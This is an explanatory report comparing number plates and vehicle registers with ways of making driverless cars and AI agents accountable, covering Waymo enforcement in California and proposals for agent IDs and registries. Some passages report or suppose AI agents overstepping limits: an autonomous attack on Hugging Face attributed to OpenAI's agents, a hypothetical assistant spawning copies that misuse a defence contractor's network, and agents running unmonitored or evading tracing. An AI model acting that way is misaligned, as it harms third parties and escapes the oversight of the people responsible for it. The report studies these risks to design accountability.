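These controls cost money and take time. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles spent $10.4 million on the change in the year to August 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Chairmans Annual Report* (2025). It has 26 people to inspect more than 17,000 dealers, or about 650 dealers each. Applicants for new licences to sell used cars waited 84 days on average, against a target of 30.

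### What has happened since

The department says the change has reduced opportunities for fraud, but it has not published a count of false plates before and after. Alan Rosen, a constable in Houston, called metal plates "a game changer" in FOX 26's *Texas 'Ghost Car' crackdown*, eight months after the law took effect. He also said his office was seeing more stolen plates on other cars. Plate readers can catch some of these stolen plates when the car doesn't match the plate's record.

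Forgers needed about two months to produce a metal version. Carscoops reported that Harris County officers stopped a Honda CR-V with a convincing temporary plate that had a sticker for its markings. The number belonged to another vehicle, and the driver said he had paid about $120, according to CarPro's *Texas Still Struggling With Fake License Plates* (2026). FOX 26's *Texas got rid of paper tags. Now, fraudsters are using fake metal plates* describes criminals who put stickers over stolen plates to sell stolen cars. Sometimes the title is also fake, and the buyer finds out only at the tax office.

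These cases show that fraud continues, but not how much of it there is. The paper tag cost $80 in 2021 and the sticker $120 in 2025. That increase is consistent with fakes having become harder to make, but two prices are very weak evidence. Thefts are also hard to count, because the department records plate replacements rather than thefts (98.7 Kiss FM). Planners in north Texas took a better approach, scheduling surveys with traffic cameras and toll readers for July and September 2025 to see whether unregistered metal plates became more common as paper ones expired, CBS News reported.

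Any improvement can't be due to metal plates alone, since the steepest reported fall in fraudulent tags came in early 2022, when the state began cutting off dealers.

### Plates from 34,000 British suppliers

In Britain the DVLA assigns registration numbers, but other businesses make the plates. Its register of suppliers lists more than 34,000 businesses, many of them garages and car dealers. A business pays a one-off fee of £40 to join and undergoes little vetting. Suppliers must ask customers for original documents that prove their identity and their right to the number, and must keep records of what they sell. If a supplier skips the document check, a customer can buy a plate with a number copied from a suitable car in the street.

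The British weakness is therefore almost the reverse of the Texan one. Sham dealers put false entries into the Texas database, but the DVLA's entry for Lawrence's Golf could be accurate even if another Golf carried the same number. Registered suppliers could have made both cars' plates from the same materials. The state adds no mark of its own to the plates, so it makes little sense to ask which is genuine, and the police have to check the cars.

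Germany also lets private firms make plates, often in shops beside the registration office. But the owner normally takes the finished plates to the office, where a clerk checks the registration and puts an official seal on each one. The office cancels the seals when the owner takes the car off the register. Germany can tolerate many manufacturers because it controls who may approve their plates. A dishonest manufacturer can still stamp any number into metal, but the plate will lack a seal.

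Sealing plates is inconvenient, and Germany has begun to relax the requirement. Since September 2023, owners who register a car online have been able to drive for up to ten days on unsealed plates with a provisional certificate while they wait for the seals to arrive by post. Britain would find the older method hard to copy because the DVLA closed its local offices in 2013.

### What a hologram or radio tag would prove

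The British Number Plate Manufacturers Association's *BNMA provides written evidence to Road Safety Strategy* (2026) proposes building security features into the plate that would let different people check different things. Manufacturers would laser a hidden watermark into the reflective sheeting, encoding the maker, batch and year. They would also add a hologram of at most 15 by 28 millimetres, containing a QR code, and put a radio tag with a unique identifier behind it.

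| Feature | What it can prove | Who can check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| German seal | The registration office approved the plate | An officer beside the car | A sealed plate moved to another car |
| Hologram | An approved manufacturer made the materials | An officer beside the car | A supplier using someone else's number |
| Watermark | Who made the sheeting, and when | An investigator examining the plate | The customer's identity |
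| Radio tag | This is the plate listed under that identifier | Someone with a reader and database access | A genuine plate moved with its tag |
| Database lookup | The number exists and fits the car's description | The police and some camera systems | An invented owner or a matching car |

None of the physical features helps a bystander, who can read the number but can't see a tiny hologram on a moving car. The watermark would mostly help after an arrest, by leading investigators towards whoever supplied the materials. The radio tag could identify a car whose plate a camera can't read, but it would also give every car another permanent identifier that somebody could log.

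The hologram would take years to become useful. British vehicles carry roughly 80 million plates, and the association's members make 20 million a year, many of them for new cars. Until drivers have replaced most of the old plates, an officer can't treat a missing hologram as suspicious. When Texas redesigned its paper tag, the wait was shorter because every legal tag in the old design expired within 60 days.

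### Who would pay

The association's members make more than 95% of British plates and have a total turnover of about £60 million a year, or £3 a plate. If the new features added £1 to the price of each plate, the members would take in another £20 million a year, a third of their current turnover. In 2020 the association proposed a scheme that it said would cost the government nothing, which presumably means motorists would pay. It also says that Britain and Ireland are the only European countries without security features in their plates, but this should be checked before anyone relies on it.

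The association's case for controlling suppliers is stronger than its case for holograms. One dishonest supplier can equip hundreds of drivers, so closing that business may achieve more than fining its customers. The association wants the DVLA to scrap its register of suppliers and start a new one with stricter entry requirements and annual fees. A fee of £100 from 34,000 suppliers would raise £3.4 million for inspections, or 17p per plate. Many small garages would probably stop making plates, which would inconvenience some drivers but leave fewer businesses to inspect. The large manufacturers would lose little, since they would still sell materials to the remaining suppliers.

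Texas got its quickest results by controlling the people who issued tags, so Britain could sensibly start with fees and audits while it tests the smart plates. Police have agreed to field trials. But audits would not stop people buying materials and making plates at home, so the DVLA would also need to know who buys the blanks.

In January 2026 the minister Lilian Greenwood said, in reply to a question, that the government was considering the recommendations in the all-party group's report on illegal plates, along with options for "more robust application and audit processes" for suppliers (Parallel Parliament). She did not commit the government to fewer suppliers, higher fees or any security feature. In March the manufacturers were still complaining that the plans were "incredibly vague".

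## Driverless cars and the missing driver

Police who trace a false plate hope to find the person who was driving, but Waymo's taxis have no human driver. The company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs them with ordinary number plates in 15 American cities. Maxwell's *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026) reports that in November 2026 somebody filmed one driving through San Francisco with a parking ticket on its windscreen, which had been written without any need to know who parked the car.

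### Parking tickets follow the plate

A parking ticket requires only a vehicle, a place and a time. The city bills the registered owner, so owner liability already covered driverless cars when they arrived. In San Francisco, Waymo received 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since the start of 2025 came to $957,008. Waymo says it is cooperating with the city and learning from its cars' mistakes.

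The ticket totals don't show much learning yet. Waymo got about 80 tickets a week in 2025 and about 145 a week in 2026, an increase of roughly 80%. Its Bay Area fleet grew by about 50%, from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, so each car seems to be getting more tickets. The comparison is rough, because some of those cars work outside the city and a busier taxi stops more often.

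The fines are also small for a company of this size. Spread over a year and a half and about a thousand cars, they come to around $1.70 per car per day, which Waymo could recover from a single fare.

In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 tickets came from one parking habit, according to CarScoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). Human taxi drivers each have their own bad habits, and a city would have to fine them one at a time, but Waymo could in principle end a habit across its whole fleet with a software update. A ticket to Waymo may therefore be more useful as a report of a fault than as a punishment.

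### An illegal U-turn in San Bruno

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a junction with traffic lights. They stopped the car but did not ticket it. A sergeant said police could leave a parking ticket with a vehicle but could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, according to Cheddar's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*. The officers reported a "glitch" to the company and hoped that reprogramming would prevent more illegal turns.

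The officers easily identified the car and the company that ran it, but California's traffic code made the driver responsible for the turn, and the car had no driver.

California's legislature could have chosen a simpler remedy. A 2017 Texas law treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. San Francisco's speed cameras don't need a driver to fine, because California's pilot scheme fines the registered owner, as New York's scheme does. But for violations that an officer sees, California's legislature created a new kind of document in 2024 and left the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write the detailed rules.

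### What happens to a notice

Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. For these taxis, the manufacturer is Waymo, which installs the driving system, rather than the carmaker. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the officer to confirm that the car was driving itself and to record the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the plate number. A bystander can usually recognize a Waymo by sight, but the plate distinguishes it from more than a thousand similar cars, so the company knows which car's records to retrieve.

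After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the registration and insurance papers in the car, or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the incident as dangerous. An officer who doesn't stop the car has 72 hours to send copies to the company and the DMV.

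The difference matters because the rules rely on the company to report itself after a traffic stop. A company that misses the deadline risks losing its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). But the DMV would first have to find out that the officer had issued a notice. Requiring officers to send the DMV a copy of every notice would be an easy improvement.

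The DMV can then ask the company for video, the car's speed, and the braking and steering commands that the software issued. It can restrict the permit by limiting the number of cars or where and when they drive, or by requiring a person in each car. It can also suspend or revoke the permit, normally with 30 days' notice but immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The company may contest a notice, and under section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

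### The missing fine

When the DMV announced the rules, it said they let police "cite AV companies for moving violations" (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). But the notice carries no fine, and Wheelfront, a motoring site, calls it essentially a formal complaint. Wheelfront also reports that the Teamsters union thought the legislation moved California "backwards".

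Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, seems less troubled. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* quotes him as saying that a fine of several hundred dollars doesn't mean much to a big company, and that there is some validity to the argument that keeping score is motivation enough. He thinks what happens as a result is what matters.

The parking tickets support Koopman's view of fines. Waymo incurred nearly a million dollars in parking fines in San Francisco while its cars got tickets at a rising rate. A moving-violation fine of similar size would probably achieve little more.

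A human driver also gets penalty points and can eventually lose their licence. A company's nearest equivalent to a licence is its permit, but no rule suspends the permit after a set number of notices. The DMV decides case by case. Covington, a law firm, points out that the rules don't define the "unreasonable risk" that justifies revoking a permit. A company could therefore collect hundreds of notices without knowing how many were too many, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the DMV was being lenient.

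There seems to be no published count of the notices police have issued since July. The DMV should have the number, because companies submit the notices through its website. According to Wheelfront, Waymo objected that publishing details of notices "could cause significant harm, including misuse by foreign entities", and the DMV replied that it would balance transparency against protecting sensitive business information. A quarterly total for each company, published beside the miles its cars had driven, would reveal little that a competitor could use. It would also let people see whether the cars were breaking the law less often.

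### The freeway order

On 5 November 2026 three Waymos drove into a stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The next day another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

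Waymo had been in similar trouble before. Its cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, and the company stopped its freeway rides. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars, as Miller reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). Potter adds that the recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, and that freeway rides resumed later in the year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions".

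The DMV could have gathered all this evidence without any notices. The May incidents happened before notices existed, and the details in the recall report came from Waymo. A video of the Interstate 280 incident spread widely online, and the DMV's rules let it question a company about credible reports from the public or on publicly accessible platforms.

Notices may still have contributed to the order. The highway patrol officers could have issued one, and under the 72-hour deadline it would have reached the DMV by 9 November, two days before the order. But the DMV's statement to the Associated Press didn't mention any notices.

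The order shows that the DMV can hurt a company without fining it. Waymo lost its freeway routes across California and then also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. News came on 30 November that it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If the police had instead given a $300 ticket to each of the three cars on Route 101, Waymo would have owed $900.

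The DMV also had no reason to single out the cars involved. Banning a dangerous human driver removes that driver from the road, but taking four Waymos out of service would have left the rest running the same software. The plates helped establish what had happened, but the remedy had to apply to the permit.

Waymo said in its defence that nobody was hurt on Route 101, and it has claimed in earlier disputes that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven ones. Even if that is right, an average over all its driving is weak evidence of how the cars behave around road workers, and the DMV had already seen one attempted fix fail. A fault that never produces a dramatic video, such as cars often rolling through stop signs, will be a harder test of California's system. Notices could be useful for detecting such a pattern if somebody counts them.

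### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a self-driving car only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. This company, called the authorised self-driving entity, will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. Regulators will be able to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They will also be able to fine the company, which gives them a penalty for faults too small to justify taking the cars off the road.

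While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is called a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge that person with an offence for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light, but the person is still responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. If the car needs the person to take over, it must give a warning and enough time to respond. The legal protection ends when the person takes control or the time runs out. For a taxi with nobody in the driving seat, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

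The protection will complicate the duty to name the driver. If a speed camera catches a self-driving car, its keeper may truthfully reply that she was in the driver's seat but the car was driving itself. A keeper who had been speeding herself would have a strong reason to send the same reply. The police could tell the true reply from the false one only by checking the car's records.

British motorists can't rely on this protection yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government brought forward its planned pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026 and aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

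### A car that changes drivers before a crash

Suppose Maria owns a car that can drive itself on freeways, and it hits a stationary van at 65 mph. Two seconds before the crash, the software detected a fault, sounded an alarm and handed control to her. A witness gives the police the plate number, and they use the register to trace the car to Maria. In California, her registration card would also identify the car as autonomous, but it wouldn't show whether the software was on.

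At 65 mph a car covers about 58 metres in two seconds, but a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 104 metres to stop. Although Maria was in control when the car hit the van, with two seconds' notice she could hardly have stopped in time. If the car had given her ten seconds, or about 290 metres, and she had spent them finishing an email, she would bear much more of the blame. A witness might see the same crash in both cases.

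| Question | Plate and register | Vehicle's log |
|---|---|---|
| Whose car was it? | Maria's | Not needed |
| When did the software stop driving? | No answer | Two seconds before impact, if the log records changes of control |
| Did the car warn Maria? | No answer | Yes, with the time of the alarm |
| Did she brake or steer? | No answer | Yes or no, if the log records what she did |
| Could a careful driver have avoided the van? | No answer | An expert could estimate it from the timings |

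A California State Assembly analysis discusses an October 2021 crash in Fremont, California, in which a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. The company was testing the car without a driver, so there was no human to blame. But a count of only those crashes in which the software was on at the moment of impact would have left this one out.

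California's rule on data recorders may have that weakness. Autonomous vehicles must record sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years in a form nobody can alter. But the rule refers to a collision "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode", which on a literal reading excludes Maria's collision. The federal crash-reporting order is better on this point because it covers any crash in which the automated system was on during the preceding 30 seconds. California now requires companies to give those federal reports to the DMV too.

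Sensor data alone would also leave out some of what the police need. It might show how far away the van was but not when the alarm sounded. Since 2017, German law has required cars of this kind to record the time and place whenever control passes between the driver and the system or the system asks the driver to take over.

Anyone can read a number plate, but investigators often need the manufacturer's help to read a driverless car's log, and the manufacturer may be at fault. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal regulator. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence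 the federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

The data can be just as hard to get when the car is privately owned. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that assists a human driver without replacing one, killed a woman in Florida. Tesla told her family's lawyers that it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert working for them recovered it from the car's computer. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla one-third responsible. Few victims could afford such an expert, which is a good reason to require companies to hand over the log in a standard format.

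Gaps in company reports can result from the reporting rules rather than dishonesty. The Frisc found that Waymo had reported a collision with a raccoon to the DMV but not a six-car crash in January 2025 that damaged a Waymo and killed a person in another car. The DMV's older reporting rule was aimed at cars being tested, which may explain the omission. The new rule covers cars in commercial service.

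### Turquoise lamps

Maria's case would be easier if people outside the car had been able to see when the software was driving. California requires an indicator inside the cabin, which most witnesses wouldn't see. Some carmakers want to add turquoise lamps on the outside. SAE International, an engineering standards body, recommends turquoise for this purpose, partly because other vehicle lights don't normally use it. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had allowed it to fit the lamps to cars with Drive Pilot, a system that can drive in slow freeway traffic while the person in the driver's seat watches a film.

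An officer who saw the lamps would know that the person watching the film might be doing nothing wrong. The lamps would also make notices of noncompliance easier to issue, because the officer has to confirm that the car was driving itself. An empty Waymo is obviously driving itself, but a private car with someone in the driving seat can look the same whether the person or the system is driving. A traffic camera that captured both the lamps and the plate would give the police some evidence that didn't come from the manufacturer.

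In Maria's crash, though, the lamps could have misled people, because they would have gone out two seconds before the impact. A witness who looked up at the sound would have seen an ordinary car with a woman at the wheel. A driver who wanted to use a phone could also fit turquoise bulbs to an ordinary car. The police would need to check the lamps against the log, just as they check a plate against the car.

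The lamps show that a machine is driving but not whose machine it is, and some proposed labels for AI agents have the same limitation. A witness would still need the plate, which in Maria's case would lead the police to her. To find the company responsible for the software, they would have to work from the car's model and perhaps its software version. Britain's Act provides for a public register of authorised vehicles, which should make the company quick to find.

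## Proposals for marking AI agents

A mark for AI agents could serve three purposes. It could disclose that an AI is acting, as turquoise lamps do on a driverless car. It could identify which agent is acting, as a number plate distinguishes one Waymo from another. Or it could make somebody answerable, by letting people trace the agent to its principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts) or to the company that runs it.

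Suppose an AI agent books all 20 tables in a restaurant for Saturday night under invented names, and nobody turns up. If the owner had known that an AI was booking, she could have asked for a deposit. If she had known which agent it was, she could have stopped it after the second table without turning away other people's agents. To recover her losses, she needs the name of someone she can sue. People tend to call a mark that provides any of these facts an ID, but few of the proposals would provide all three.

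### Disclosure under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies that supply AI systems to make sure that people who interact directly with a system know it is an AI, at the latest when the first exchange begins. This duty, in Article 50(1), has applied since August 2026. It doesn't cover cases where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or some systems used against crime. A large company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California has had a narrower law since 2019, which forbids using a bot to deceive people about what it is in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

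This requires no register, because the notice is the same for every AI. The duty also protects only human beings. If the agent telephoned the restaurant, the owner would be entitled to know that she was talking to a machine, but if it filled in the booking form on her website, the duty probably wouldn't apply, because there would be no person at the other end. Much of what agents do is send requests to other software, which the duty probably wouldn't cover either.

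### Three papers by Alan Chan and colleagues

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, led three papers that moved from labelling agents towards finding the people behind them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier that the deployer, the company running the agent for its users, would attach to the agent's outputs. It left much of the design open. A deployer could mark everything or only important acts, such as purchases and large requests for computing power. An image might carry a watermark, and a request to another company's software could carry an extra line of text. In a bank transfer, the bank, the recipient or both might see the identifier. The identifier could identify the specific agent or only disclose that some agent was involved.

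The identifier could also link to an "agent card" describing the underlying AI system, the tools the agent can use and the people involved, possibly including the user. If people complained that an agent was running financial scams, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find the agent's card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

Labels for AI agents depend on a deployer to add them. A company that runs agents already sees their inputs and outputs, so it can add a label fairly easily. Somebody who downloads a model and runs it at home can leave the label off. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for customers who rent enough computing power to run vast numbers of agents, but that would not catch one agent on a home computer.

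A notice that an AI is present also doesn't help people decide whether to trust it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, pointed out that a law like Article 50 can leave people unaware of which AI they are dealing with. They proposed an ID for every "instance" of an AI system, roughly a single chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. These IDs would be much more specific than a number plate, which stays the same for every trip a vehicle makes.

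Each ID would consist of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string of characters, which could join a code for the system to a code for the instance. The attributes are anything useful to know about the instance. For a first version, the paper suggests documentation of the system, a database of its past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created.

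Those links matter most when an agent delegates. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different companies, to make them. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the companies that ran the sub-agents, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

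The paper acknowledges that the IDs might only save time in this scenario, since the police could often trace the calls through internet addresses instead. A scammer could also choose a company that doesn't issue IDs, unless the telephone service refused calls without one. Even a customer of a company that does issue IDs could break the link between two sessions by copying the text of the first into the second by hand.

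An ID is also worthless if anyone can fake it. An attacker could try to alter an ID on its way to the recipient, but ordinary web encryption prevents this. He could also invent an ID and claim that a reputable company issued it, which is like forging a plate. If real issuers sign their IDs digitally, recipients can detect the forgery. Or he could attach a genuine ID to his own agent, as criminals do with cloned plates. To stop that, the issuer has to bind the ID cryptographically to what the agent sent. Chan and colleagues leave aside whether the issuer is trustworthy and whether the ID's attributes are accurate, which were the problems Texas had with its car dealers.

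"IDs for AI Systems" recommended only limited experiments. It said that IDs seemed most worthwhile where an agent moves large sums of money or contacts people, and that services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how many requests they can make. The ID would not normally name the user. The deployer could keep a private record of which account each ID belonged to, so holding the user answerable would depend on the deployer having that record and handing it over.

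The comparison with number plates comes from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which defines "identity binding" as checking the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or to something the agent did. For example, an internet phone call made by an agent could carry a link to the person controlling it. The paper draws a parallel with the way "cars are associated to drivers through license plates and registries".

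This overstates what vehicle registers do, since they identify only the keeper, who may not have been driving. An agent bound to an identity would leave a similar gap, because the account holder may not have given the instructions. Chan and colleagues partly recognise this, noting that a manager who reviews an agent's work, or the company that employs its user, might share responsibility, so an agent could be bound to several identities.

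Binding need not make anyone's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for good reason, much as internet providers give the police details of their customers. Besides helping victims, binding could make it harder for one person to pretend to be many people. The paper's example is a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music with AI and creating many fake accounts to stream it.

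In this third paper, the ID can hold the bound identity along with certificates about which tools the agent can use or how closely people supervise it. Certificates have a poor precedent on the web. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without it, presumably because the least trustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal.

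### A register that holds back the names

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the most concrete plan for registering agents, which came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026 attended by 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Gillian Hadfield, also a senior author of Chan's 2025 paper, is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. The other two work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

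An agent would first register with a third party, which would tie it to a principal. The registry would then issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", a code for use with one counterparty only. A restaurant would see one code and the agent's bank another, whereas everyone who sees a number plate sees the same pseudonym. Two businesses could not tell by comparing codes that they had dealt with the same agent.

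The registry would also hold a profile of the agent. The profile would include an "agent bill of materials", which lists the agent's AI models, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent. It would also name the principal, set out what the agent is permitted to do and who gave that permission, and could include other details such as the agent's goals.

Each business would decide how much of this to check. The restaurant owner might ignore the code when an agent books a table for two. For a party of 12, she might check that the code exists, to confirm that somebody had registered the agent. If an agent tried to book the whole restaurant, she could ask the registry whether it had permission to spend that much. A bank could refuse a large transfer until it learned the principal's name.

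If the agent did harm, the victim would take the code to the registry. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data, including the link between the code and the principal, and disclose it only "in response to due process of law". That presumably means a court order or similar. It is stricter than the "reasonable cause" test that British parking firms have to meet.

Separate codes protect privacy but make it harder to detect an agent that harms several parties. If the same agent empties ten restaurants, each owner has a different code and has lost one Saturday's business, which may not justify hiring a lawyer. Only the registry could see that all ten codes belonged to one agent, and it would notice only if it collected complaints. Chan and colleagues had listed detecting such agents among the uses of an ID. A single permanent code would make that much easier, but it would also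 let businesses track the agent's owner.

Hadfield and colleagues don't specify who would run the registry, or how it would check that a principal exists and has agreed to be responsible. They want any system to handle agents that copy themselves or merge, and agents that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years, but they don't explain what happens to a code when its agent makes a thousand copies of itself. They believe the system could start without new legislation or a new public body if companies adopted technical standards that mostly exist already.

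Hadfield and colleagues want a register partly because of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously. They write that the agents were "eventually able to be traced back to OpenAI", but they don't describe how. No general register of agents existed, so whoever traced them must have used other evidence. Attribution therefore succeeded without a plate, though the agents belonged to a large company well known in the field.

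Hadfield and colleagues worry about criminals who cover their tracks, and about AIs with no human principal that run themselves on poorly monitored computers. These cases could be harder for a registration scheme, because neither group has an obvious reason to register.

### Telling one AI from another

If the registry works, the restaurant owner might learn that the agent acted for a retired teacher who had asked it to find her a table for two. Suing the teacher seems harsh, and it might not change what the agent does next. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identification to mean tying an AI's act to a human being, as the registry does here. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identification, which distinguishes AI agents from one another so that the law can hold the agents themselves responsible.

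One proposal begins with an invented case from 2030. A man lets an AI assistant, Claude, speed up his home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which consult AI models from other companies and an online mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the change. It is also unclear how many AIs took part. The original Claude and its copies could count as one agent because they started out identical, or as 18 because each had its own task and memory.

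Thin identification is hard in such a case partly because people have reasons to obstruct it. Anyone who runs an agent risks liability for it, so even someone who means no harm would prefer it to be hard to trace. Criminals already hide behind stolen identities and shell companies, and starting another copy of an AI is far easier than acquiring either.

The case for thick identification rests on a comparison with employees. If a Walmart worker went on a killing spree, it would be absurd for the law to punish only Walmart. The company may be at fault if it ignored warnings, but often it could not have known, whereas the worker could have chosen not to kill. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents will often be in the worker's position, because their users can't foresee or supervise every decision, since people delegate to avoid doing so. An agent that pursues goals should respond to a penalty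 that interferes with those goals, whether or not it is conscious. The penalty has to fall on the agent that misbehaved, so the law must be able to tell that agent from others.

Their solution is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Identifiable people would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. The law would treat an act as the company's only if it carried the certificate. Every such act would lead back to the owners, which would provide thin identification.

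Thick identification would come about more gradually. An AI needs computing power to run, and the A-corp would own that power and the money to buy more. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because any other AI might waste or steal the assets. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Those that survived would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and a court could influence them by taking their money, regardless of how many copies of which models were working inside.

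The theory depends on AIs looking after a company's assets roughly as a human owner would, but an agent that exists only for one task may have no reason to care about next year's budget. The certificate also covers only acts that the agent wants the law to recognise, so an agent breaking into a network is unlikely to present one. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and they rely on legal requirements at points that agents can't easily avoid, such as access to American markets and to computing power.

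Hadfield and colleagues are less sure that such AI companies are necessary. They point out that existing negligence, property and corporate law can already hold people responsible for their agents, and that owners might use an AI's legal personality to escape liability. Argentina's Congress is nonetheless considering President Javier Milei's proposal for such companies, and Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026.

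### Signed web requests

The marks closest to general use, apart from the AI Act's notice, are signed web requests and the agent code planned in Estonia. These two and the workshop's plan all differ in who keeps the records and what a stranger can learn from the mark.

| Mark | Who keeps the records | What they check first | What a stranger learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act notice | Nobody | Nothing | An AI is acting |
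| Signed web request | Each operator publishes its own keys | Control of a web domain | Whose software is acting |
| Estonian agent code | The state | The owner's identity | An AI is acting for somebody |
| Code proposed by Hadfield and colleagues | A third party, not yet chosen | Not specified | Somebody has registered this agent |

Most web requests have long included a line naming the software that sent them, but a program can put any name there, much as New York's motorists could paint any initials on their cars in 1901. Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare has promoted since 2025, adds a signature that is harder for other programs to copy.

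The company operating the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard address on its website. When the agent visits another site, its software uses the secret key to sign part of the request, including the name of the site and the signature's expiry time. It also adds a line giving the address of the operator's website. The visited site fetches the public key from that address to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the request came from somebody with the operator's secret key. Someone who copied the signature could not use it on a different site or after it had expired.

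OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests in this way. A restaurant whose website checked signatures would learn that the bookings came from OpenAI's agent, but not which copy had made them or on whose behalf. The signature identifies the company, much as the name on a taxi's door identifies the firm but not the particular car. The restaurant could block every ChatGPT agent or complain to OpenAI, which may be able to find the account.

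No central authority vets the operators. Anyone who controls a web domain can publish a key, including a criminal who has just registered the domain, so a valid signature proves where a request came from but not that the sender is honest. Cloudflare and other companies that protect websites therefore keep their own lists of operators they recognise. A draft standard also describes a card on which an operator can give its name, a contact address and the purpose of its agent, and anybody could compile a register of these cards.

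The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the method in 2025. Amazon began offering signatures that October for agents that browse from its cloud, and Visa announced a system based on the same method to help shops recognise agents it has approved.

Neither a list of supporters nor the best-known traffic figures show how many requests from agents carry a signature. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 Cloudflare report that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by more than 1,700%. Those figures measure how much traffic there is to mark, and they probably leave out agents that pass for people using an ordinary browser.

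### Estonia's agent code

Estonia is the country furthest along with an official ID code for AI agents. In June 2026 an advisory board to the prime minister, Kristen Michal, agreed to create "AI ID codes" for agents that act for people, companies or other organisations. According to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), owners could limit an agent's powers, for example to viewing data or to making payments up to a certain amount. At present, people may have to give an AI assistant access to everything they can do themselves.

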